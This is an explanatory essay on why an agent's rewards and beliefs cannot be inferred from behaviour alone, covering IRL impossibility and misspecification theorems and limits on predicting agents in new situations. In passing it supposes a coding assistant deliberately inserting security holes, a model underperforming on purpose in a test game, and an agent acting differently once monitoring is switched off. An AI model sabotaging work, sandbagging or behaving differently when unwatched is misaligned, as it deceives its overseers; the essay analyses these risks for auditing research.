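Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they assume nothing about which hypotheses are more plausible. The usual solution is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If an agent has pressed left a million times, we sensibly bet that it always presses left, rather than that it presses left a million times and then switches to right, because the first explanation is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann's second and stronger result is that this preference does not solve the problem of inferring rewards.

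They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which exist for every policy π and generalise the three accounts of the left-presser:

- **Indifferent:** the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- **Greedy:** the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
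- **Anti-greedy:** the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

When applied to a person, the indifferent pair implies that she acts purely on reflex. The greedy pair implies that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so if she loses her keys, she meant to lose them. The anti-greedy pair implies that she hates everything she does and always does what she hates most.

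The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy itself, because a few fixed lines turn a program for the policy into a program for any of them. For the greedy pair, those lines are "return 1 if this action matches the policy's and 0 otherwise" and "pick the highest". No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R produces the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each conversion adds at most 100. Then the shortest program for any compatible pair has at least 999,900 bits, and the shortest for each degenerate pair has at most 1,000,100. The correct pair's program can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than a degenerate pair's, and it may be far longer.

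Reversing the signs is cheaper still. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so if (p, R) is compatible, (−p, −R) is too, and describing it takes little more than two minus signs. This applies to every compatible pair, including whichever one we would consider correct. If someone wants to be healthy and plans badly, the reversed account says that she wants to be ill and plans badly in the mirror-image way.

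These results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Occam's razor would find the correct pair in a language designed to write that pair as "0" and make every other pair extremely long. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, and call the two propositions semi-formal. They then prove versions of both for languages in which none of the conversions adds more than c bits, where c seems intuitively small.

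The size of c matters because, under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable than the original, and an observer could then claim to know the sign of the reward. But her confidence would have no basis in the agent's behaviour, because whether "pick the highest" or "pick the lowest" is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. A NeurIPS referee objected that the submitted version put no upper limit on a similar constant.

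Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity, or only the planner's, fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but others replace them, such as one that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the rest. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* explains the result more plainly. In a note introducing it, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and that it suggests but doesn't prove that the regularisation used in machine learning would also fail.

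### Whether the right answer is more complex

So far the degenerate pairs are at best as simple as the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, on the basis of qualitative arguments, that a reasonable pair, one that agrees with human judgement about what is rational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer.

The main argument is that a reasonable planner-reward pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, because the agent never makes a mistake under the indifferent and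 greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

They add that human judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on a well-known puzzle about choices under risk. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So a reasonable pair of reward and rationality would contain information about the person who chose it as well as about the agent. Thinkers have also looked for a simple procedure to separate wishes from errors for thousands of years and have not found one.

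These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the other pairs that fit. The policy is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might itself work by combining her wishes with her biases. In that case the reasonable pair would be about as simple as any other that fits. I can't rule this out from the paper's arguments, but even then simplicity would not single out the reasonable pair, because the reversed pair would fit the behaviour and be about as simple.

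### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that the inference needs but observation cannot supply. One example is that people are not usually trying to hurt themselves. Boltzmann rationality is another, and a strong one, since it doesn't allow for systematic errors.

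In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader thought that we need to assume only a little common sense. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this choice was enough to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent accounts of his behaviour. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to specifying the right answer by hand.

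Earlier in the same discussion, another commenter had proposed general constraints, such as that people are much better than chance at getting what they want, and the reader who gave the knife example had defended them. A third commenter objected that such a constraint might be false. If human actions are making a dystopia more likely than random actions would, an AI that assumed the constraint would infer that people want the dystopia. Despite this objection, I think the reader's best point holds. The need for some assumptions is not a strong argument against IRL if good ones are easy to find. Nobody in the exchange tested a set of assumptions on data, so how easy they are to find remains an open question.

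Armstrong's later work tries to supply the assumptions needed to separate reward from rationality. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people's models of one another are so alike. He proposes extracting those shared models and building them into the learner. A critic replied that identifying how people infer preferences is just as hard as identifying the preferences. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but thought neither task was insoluble.

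Stuart Armstrong developed the idea into a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring, but people must supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. The method starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that A is better than B within whatever mental model the person was using at the time. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it sorts these judgements into levels, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into one utility function.

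### From people to trained AI

The first theorem applies unchanged to AI systems because its proof holds for any policy, including a trained network's. The reversed pair carries over for the same reason.

The conjecture that the right answer is more complex carries over less well. Suppose a corridor robot really plans, choosing the gem or the coin by their values and distances in a corridor of any length. The shortest program for its behaviour is probably close to "the gem is worth 2, the coin is worth 1, take the best route", with no list of biases. A language model is more like a person, because it has many quirks and an observer has to decide which of them are errors. If it refuses a harmless request, for example, it may have misread the request, or it may be avoiding a whole subject on purpose.

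Observers can also assume less about language models than about animals. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), we can be fairly sure of animals' main drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), but what drives a language model has, if any, is contested. The paper also notes that a language model in conversation has no clear line between acting and speaking. If a person claims to be on a diet and then eats a cake, we believe the action over the claim. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it has only produced two pieces of text, and it isn't obvious which one should count as the action. The paper suggests studying models that act, such as coding agents, because their actions can conflict with what they say. Armstrong's optimism rests on how well people model other people, and I don't expect it to transfer to language models.

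The ambiguity can matter even to an auditor who only wants to predict what a system will do. It would be harmless if the auditor knew the whole policy, because compatible pairs all give the same predictions. But real auditors know only part of the policy, and two pairs that match on that part can differ on the rest. The decomposition also matters when the planner changes while the reward stays the same, which is one way to think about an upgrade in capability. The two accounts of the coding assistant give the same predictions for the current version but different ones for its successor.

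### Three kinds of evidence beyond behaviour

An auditor of an AI system may have a record of the training reward, whereas the theorem assumes an observer who knows only the environment and the policy. A training procedure is formally a planner, since it takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the corridor robot's developers rewarded it for gems, they know without guessing that the training procedure and the gem reward form a compatible pair. They also know that the procedure increases reward instead of reducing it, so the sign is settled.

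But this pair explains how the developers produced the robot, not what the robot pursues. Inferring the robot's goal from its training reward requires the normative assumption that training passes its reward on to the agent. That assumption fails if the robot has only learned to walk right. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar move for people, which redefines human biases as rational behaviour in the environment where humans evolved. They reject it because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

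Saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide a little more evidence than the final policy alone. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) shows a language model how another model's answers changed over training and asks it which objectives the trained model appears to be optimising for. Each proposed objective must show a clear trend and be understandable to a typical person. However, the trend may run in either direction, so the method can also pick out something the model got steadily worse at, and an observer would still have to decide whether the model was avoiding that thing or had lost some skill. The requirement that people can understand the objective is also a normative assumption, since a model's objectives may not be ones people would find natural.

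The second resource is access to the system's internal computation. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, expect to lose and want to flatter him. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives. Now suppose we can read which of two algorithms Alice runs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both call, but most readers would say that Alice wants money if she runs the first and wants to flatter Bob if she runs the second.

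Two agents with the same policy can differ inside, and the theorem doesn't cover that difference. The example also offsets a different desire with a different belief about Bob's cards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as the main unknown. But we can read an agent's desires from its internals only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning, and nobody has named the variables in a neural network. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that looking inside escapes the theorem, but only by making the normative assumption that the judgements of better and worse inside an agent's mental models are its preferences. One critic replied that a person who imagines someone else also has that person's models and judgements in her head, so an observer needs a rule for telling whose are whose. The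 problem seems at least as serious for a language model, which produces text in the voices of many people.

Sometimes even an agent's complete program doesn't settle what the agent values. Armstrong's *Humans have no values* describes an agent H whose whole program is to press button B(0) until an outside observer presses a button X, then switch to B(1), switch back if someone presses X again, and shut off after a fixed number of turns. This program fits three readings. H might value pressing B(0), in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It might value pressing B(1), in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X might change which of the two it enjoys.

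Researchers often look for goals inside a network by training a classifier on its internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe one study in which the classifier learned to tell networks trained on sparse rewards from networks trained on dense ones. The researchers made a normative assumption when they treated the sparse-reward label as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness, behavioural or internal, is objective, and that each one only shows how well a formal model fits a system. I think this is too pessimistic, because a fit that lets us predict behaviour is useful even if another description would fit equally well.

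The third resource is the ability to retrain, which changes the problem most. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees what the planner does with a single reward function, but a developer can run the training procedure with another one and observe the resulting behaviour. In the left-presser example, a developer can tell the three planners apart with two training runs, the first giving a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and the second swapping them. The maximiser presses left and then right, the minimiser presses right and then left, and the machine that ignores rewards presses left both times.

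This evidence lies outside the theorem, but it is about the training procedure. Each run produces a new agent. Treating it as the old agent with a different reward means assuming that retraining changed the agent's objective but not its skills or biases. No run can confirm that, because it produces only another policy, which the developer would again have to separate into reward and rationality. Two runs with the same reward might also produce agents with different objectives.

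Developers can make the assumption more plausible by keeping the retraining small. Suppose they reward the coding assistant for secure code on a handful of examples and the security holes disappear. A handful is probably too few to teach secure programming, so the assistant probably had the skill already, which counts against the explanation that it was trying its best and failing. This doesn't establish sabotage, because an assistant that knew how to write secure code but had never received any reward for doing so would respond the same way.

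## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the agent is wrong

Behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's reward and its planner, so practical methods assume a planner and infer only the reward. They usually assume that the agent is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, but real agents are rarely exactly either. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who expects only random mistakes would conclude that she wants to smoke, because a random mistake would be unlikely to recur every day. The inferred reward would predict her behaviour well but be wrong about what she values.

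### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward goes wrong. The agent has a true reward R* and turns it into behaviour with its real planner g. The observer sees the policy g(R*), assumes a planner f, and reports a reward R_h that would have produced the same policy:

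f(R_h) = g(R*)

The assumed planner f is robust to the error if the inferred reward R_h is close enough to the true reward R* for every possible R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that the agent's actual planner g can produce, since otherwise the observer might see behaviour that no reward explains under f.

"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The errors that each common planner tolerates are:

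| Assumed planner | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | A wrong weight on variety, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. For example, if the agent can stop at A for a reward of 1 or go on to B for a reward of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9, going on is worth 1.8. With β = 1, the agent goes on 69% of the time. From this behaviour, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers that the two options differ in value by 0.4, when they actually differ by 0.8. All the inferred rewards are half their true size, so their ranking stays the same.

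A maximum-entropy agent, which gets a bonus for varied behaviour, can easily fall outside the tolerated errors. If B in the example had four exits, each worth 0, and stopping still earned 1, going would be a mistake. But an agent that puts a weight of 1 on variety would value the choice between the four exits at ln 4, which is about 1.25 after discounting, so it would go 56% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would conclude that going is worth about 0.25 more than stopping.

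### Small errors in the discount factor or the environment

None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question open. They answered it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between rewards that ignores any difference shaping, redistribution and scaling can produce. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for almost any two rewards picked at random. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other.

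"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" proves that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. The result covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners in every environment where the agent's actions affect which state comes next.

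Suppose the agent in the original example discounts by 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer could report a reward of 1 for stopping, 90.8 for going and −100 for ending from B. At 0.89, going is worth 90.8 − 89 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 for stopping, so the reported reward fits the data perfectly. At 0.9, going is worth only 90.8 − 90 = 0.8, so under the agent's real discount factor the same reward favours stopping. If the assumed discount factor were off by only 0.001, a penalty of 1,000 at B would have the same effect.

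Few observers would report such a reward. One who assumed that going itself earns nothing, and who fixed the reward for stopping at 1, would put the reward for ending from B at 2.02 instead of 2, a trivial error. So the theorem shows that the data don't rule out such a reward, and that only a restriction on the rewards considered could. Skalse and Abate accept that a restriction could avoid the result, provided that it doesn't also exclude the true reward. In the extreme case where the agent gets a reward for only one transition, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so assuming a wrong one does no harm.

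A wrong transition rule causes the same problem. In one of their examples, a robot moves on a slippery grid, where steering right moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Steering right earns 1 on average under both, so the robot behaves identically. An observer wrongly assumes the floor isn't slippery. On a dry floor, the first reward favours steering right and the second favours steering left, so the distance between them is 1. Any reward the observer reports must be at least 0.5 away from one of them, and the observer can't tell from the data which one the robot has.

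Even an observer who assumes the right planner has to estimate the agent's policy from a sample of its behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. For example, an agent with β = 1 that values the left button 0.01 above the right presses it 50.25% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preference presses it 49.75% of the time. Telling the two agents apart reliably takes well over 100,000 presses. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect the policy, plus a tiny preference.

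These are all worst cases, and the experimental evidence is milder. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) ran IRL with many models of human bias from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. This is some reason to think improving the planner is worthwhile, though nothing guarantees it.

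### Agents that change their minds

Another problem is that the agent may not have a discount factor. Exponential discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. It is the only form of discounting under which the passing of time never changes an agent's preference between two plans. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), fits people's choices better.

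Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym example to show how agents with the same reward can behave differently. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. The agent discounts a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), with k = 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and never buys. An observer who doesn't know the agent's type can therefore easily infer the wrong reward.

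Skalse and Abate define Boltzmann versions of the three agents and prove that, even with unlimited data and a known agent type and discount function, the inferred reward is too ambiguous to determine what the agent should do if it discounted exponentially. This holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless the exponential discount factor equals the weight the agent gives to the next step.

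The example with A and B shows how this happens. If the agent's discount factor is 1/2, going is worth 2/2 = 1, the same as stopping, so it goes half the time. It would also go half the time if going earned 1.5 and ending from B earned −1. Someone planning for the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should go under the first reward, where going is worth 1.8, and stop under the second, where it is worth 0.6. So an observer who regards the agent's impatience as a flaw can't correct for it from behaviour alone, because the behaviour fits both rewards.

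The same theorem covers agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything later. This may describe some trained networks better than any smooth discount curve does. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function.

### Learning the mistakes instead of assuming them

An observer who doubts the standard planners could try to infer the agent's mistakes along with its reward. Evans and colleagues do this for simulated people choosing where to eat. Each possible agent has its own values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, level of random noise and discount rate, and is either naive, sophisticated or free of time inconsistency. They then use Bayes' rule to infer a joint probability distribution over all of these from a few walks around a grid.

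In one set of three walks, the agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because an agent that prefers the café but gives in to temptation near a doughnut shop would also produce these walks. This probability depends on the prior and would be higher if the prior made high noise less likely. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar walks, and the explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings. These ratings support the model less strongly because the participants had already seen the agent go to the café on earlier walks.

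The extra input was a list of possible biases, written by hand, with a prior probability for each setting. The method can weigh the listed biases but cannot discover others. The list also excludes agents that systematically choose what they like least, because the noise setting runs only from random choice to perfect choice. This exclusion is a normative assumption. Without it, the opposite preferences, combined with a tendency to choose the least-liked option, would explain each agent's behaviour equally well.

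Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of assuming a particular bias. Because of the impossibility theorem, behaviour alone can't train such a network, so they also used either some tasks in which the demonstrator's reward was already known, or the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Skalse and Abate describe the method as learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, with significant practical difficulties. The learned planner could do better than a wrong assumption about the bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

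Known rewards are easier to arrange for an AI system than for a person. An examiner could give a language model a game with the points stated in the prompt, measure its mistakes, and use them to model how it pursues objectives nobody has stated. This assumes that the model plans equally well in both cases. The assumption fails if the model deliberately underperforms in the game, or if it has practised games far more than anything else.

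Paul Christiano's essay *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* examines the problem with unlimited data and computing power. The observer has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find only some reasonable account of what she wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open. The observer still needs a model of the person's mistakes, and better prediction doesn't supply one. For example, a perfect model of a chess player predicts her blunders as accurately as her good moves, but doesn't identify which moves are blunders. Christiano offers no method for obtaining a model of mistakes.

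### The assumptions in language-model studies

Current studies of language models tend to use one temperature for all prompts, write the reward as a weighted sum of text features, treat each answer as a single decision, and treat a pair of answers as if the model had chosen between them. The theory gives more reason to doubt some of these assumptions than others.

Assuming a fixed temperature is safe if the assumed value is off by the same factor on every prompt, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. It is unsafe if the model is more reliable on some prompts than on others. Suppose a model values a good answer 1 more than a bad one for both coding and jokes, but chooses with β = 4 when coding and β = 1 when joking. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer a difference of 4 for coding and 1 for jokes, and conclude that the model cares four times as much about coding.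 The observer would still identify the best answer to each prompt, but would get the trade-offs between prompts wrong by treating greater reliability as a stronger preference.

The sampling temperature that a developer sets also differs from β, because it acts on each token instead of the whole answer. For example, a model might start its answer with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time, where X has two equally likely endings and Y has one. The Y answer is the most probable, at 40% against 30% for each X answer. If the developer halves the temperature, each X answer rises to 35% and the Y answer falls to 31%. An observer who treats whole answers as actions would infer opposite preferences from the same model at the two settings.

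Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features has more theoretical support. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the possible rewards in this way doesn't make inference with the standard planners less robust to misspecification, and it may exclude some of the extreme rewards behind the worst cases. But their results assume that the true reward is in the restricted set. If the features include length but not accuracy, and accurate answers tend to be longer, the fitted reward will favour length. There may also be no reward in the restricted set that reproduces the model's behaviour, and the theory gives no guarantee for that case.

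Treating an answer as a single decision removes the two most fragile parameters, the discount factor and the transition model. This is reasonable when the conversation ends with the answer, but doubtful for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools. If a model asks clarifying questions because they lead to better answers later, a one-step fit will assign reward to the questions themselves. It will then predict that the model asks them even when nobody can reply. A step-by-step model would avoid this, but the observer would have to specify a discount factor and a model of how users and tools respond, and the theoretical guarantees allow no error in either.

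The most doubtful assumption is that the trained model chose between the two outputs in a pair, because it was choosing among everything it could have written. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that a mistake about which options an agent had can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Suppose the base model writes a vicious insult and the trained model writes a mild one. If those were the only options, the mild insult would be evidence that the trained model values politeness, but it could have written many polite answers and did not.

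## How far past behaviour determines behaviour in new situations

Even an auditor who knows an AI system's reward and planner exactly may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its choice also depends on what it expects each action to cause. For example, a driver who wants to get home quickly and takes the motorway every evening may or may not take it in heavy snow, depending on how she thinks snow affects traffic. Her trips in fine weather don't reveal that belief.

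*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and notes that an AI system's beliefs and desires are often both unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind remove one of these unknowns by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goal as well as its past behaviour. They then work out what the agent might still do in new situations.

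### A known goal and an unknown model of the world

Structural causal models can describe both the world and the agent's picture of it. Such a model lists variables and gives a rule for computing each one from other variables in the list and from unobserved background factors. It also gives the probabilities of those factors. To predict the effect of an intervention, you replace the rule for the variable that someone has changed and leave the other rules alone. For example, a barometer's rule makes its needle fall when the air pressure falls. Pushing the needle down by hand replaces that rule but doesn't change the weather.

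The agent has an internal causal model that the observer can't see, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that scores the outcome. The observer sees the utility every time, as a developer would after training the agent on a recorded signal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt claim only that a causal model can represent how a network makes decisions, not that the network literally contains one.

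They link the internal model to the data with an assumption they call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model assigns the correct probabilities to the outcomes of every decision there. They consider this reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. The observer also needs data on every decision, including those the agent would normally avoid, so the agent must sometimes have tried each one.

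In the familiar environment, the observer can predict the agent's choice by computing the average utility of each decision and picking the highest. In a changed environment, the agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is suboptimal under every internal model that fits the data, so that the observer can rule it out. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability is a useful safety guarantee if the decisions ruled out are the dangerous ones.

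### Two models that agree on everything observed

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments; call them the tablet and the injection. Patients come in five equally common types, which depend on things like fitness that nobody records. The type determines the patient's blood pressure and whether each treatment works:

| Type (20% each) | Blood pressure | Recovers with tablet | Recovers with injection |
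|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

The AI's utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The injection works for 60% of patients and the tablet for 40%, so a grounded AI gives the injection. The injection looks even better for patients with high blood pressure, since all of them recover with it and only half recover with the tablet.

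Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to high. It seems obvious that the AI will still choose the injection. But the patients who had high blood pressure anyway are types 1 and 4, and the second drug also raises the blood pressure of types 2, 3 and 5. Nobody has seen how those patients respond to either treatment with high blood pressure, so the AI's internal model can fill the gap in different ways. Here are two of them, with the recoveries each one predicts once everyone's blood pressure is high:

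| Type | Model X: tablet | Model X: injection | Model Y: tablet | Model Y: injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Recovery rate** | **20%** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** |

When nobody takes the second drug, both models reproduce the first table exactly, so no amount of data from the original patients could favour one over the other. An AI with model X would give the injection and an AI with model Y would give the tablet, even though both AIs are grounded and have the objective of helping patients recover.

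Model Y could also be true. The injection might help some people because of how they live, which also raises their blood pressure. A drug that raises other people's blood pressure wouldn't change how they live, so the injection might not help them.

### The theorem

Bellot, Richens and Everitt turn this into a general test. The agent's preference gap between decisions d and d\* is the utility it expects from d in the new environment minus the utility it expects from d\*. Their Theorem 1 covers an intervention that sets some variables Z to fixed values z, in a situation where the agent observes context c. It uses the lowest utility the agent could expect from d and the highest it could expect from d\*:

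lowest(d) = a_d · m_d / (m_d + u_d)

highest(d\*) = (a_d\* · m_d\* + u_d\*) / (m_d\* + u_d\*)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions,

lowest(d) − highest(d\*) > 0

Every term comes from the environment the observer has already watched:

- m_d is the share of cases, when the agent takes decision d, in which Z already had the value that the intervention will impose and the context was c.
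- a_d is the average utility in those cases.
- u_d is the share in which Z had some other value. These are the cases the intervention will change, and the data don't reveal how they will turn out.

d is calculated as if all the unseen cases turn out badly, and d\* as if they all turn out well. The unseen cases also appear in the denominators because the intervention might move them into context c.

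In the medical example there is no context to condition on, so both denominators equal 1. High blood pressure occurs in 40% of cases. For the injection against the tablet, the theorem gives

lowest(injection) = 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

highest(tablet) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8

lower bound on the gap = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

and for the tablet against the injection,

lowest(tablet) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

highest(injection) = 1 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

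lower bound on the gap = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

The observer could rule out the tablet only if the first bound were above zero, and the injection only if the second were above zero. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can rule out neither option. The AI may believe the injection's advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the past behaviour narrows it, but not enough to show whether the AI believes the advantage is positive or negative.

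The theorem attaches no probabilities to the models that fit, so the range's lean towards the injection doesn't mean the AI will probably choose it. The paper lists this as a possible limitation and contrasts the theorem with work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024), who give each theory of the environment a probability based on the data and use these to derive a probability of harm.

The proof of the theorem's "only if" half constructs a single internal model that matches all the data and gives both the lowest value for d and the highest for d\*. So when the test fails, better statistical analysis of the same observations won't help, and the observer needs different observations or further assumptions.

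The calculation uses the outcomes of decisions but not how often the agent chose each one. If the agent is grounded and maximises a known utility, its choices in the old environment give no information beyond those outcomes. A doctor with the same records and no further assumptions would be equally uncertain about which treatment is better. The method comes from bounds on causal effects that James Robins, Charles Manski and others worked out around 1990. The theorem extends that work by showing that an agent's beliefs can range as widely as the truth could, given the same evidence.

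### When the data can rule an action out

If there is no context and the decision doesn't affect Z, the theorem simplifies. Let p be the share of past cases in which Z already had the new value, and let the lead be the average utility of d minus that of d\* in those cases. The observer can rule out d\* if

lead > (1 − p) / p

This shows how much the overlap between old and new situations matters:

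| Past cases that already match the new situation | Lead needed to rule out the worse action |
|---|---|
| 50% or fewer | Impossible |
| 60% | More than 0.67 |
| 80% | More than 0.25 |
| 90% | More than 0.11 |
| 99% | More than 0.01 |

In the medical example the lead is 0.5, which would be enough if more than two thirds of the original patients had had high blood pressure. At 70%, the injection's lowest possible value would be 0.7 and the tablet's highest would be 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose the tablet. At the actual 40%, the lead would be too small even if the injection had cured every patient with high blood pressure and the tablet had cured none.

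The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose developers have always monitored it. If they switch the monitoring off, p is 0 and the lead is undefined, so the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. This holds even if the developers know the agent's goal, because the agent could believe anything about what happens when it isn't monitored. If they had switched the monitoring off at random in 90% of training runs, a moderate lead for the safe action in those runs would have been enough.

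Context makes prediction harder. The condition becomes

m × lead > 1 − p

where m is the share of past cases that match both the new value of Z and the context.

Suppose 90% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and 5% had high blood pressure and felt dizzy. For the observer to predict the treatment for this second group, the lead would have to exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is impossible. The threshold is this high because raising the other patients' blood pressure might make them dizzy, and they could then outnumber the dizzy patients in the data. An observer who knew that blood pressure doesn't cause dizziness could do better, but the theorem doesn't assume that knowledge.

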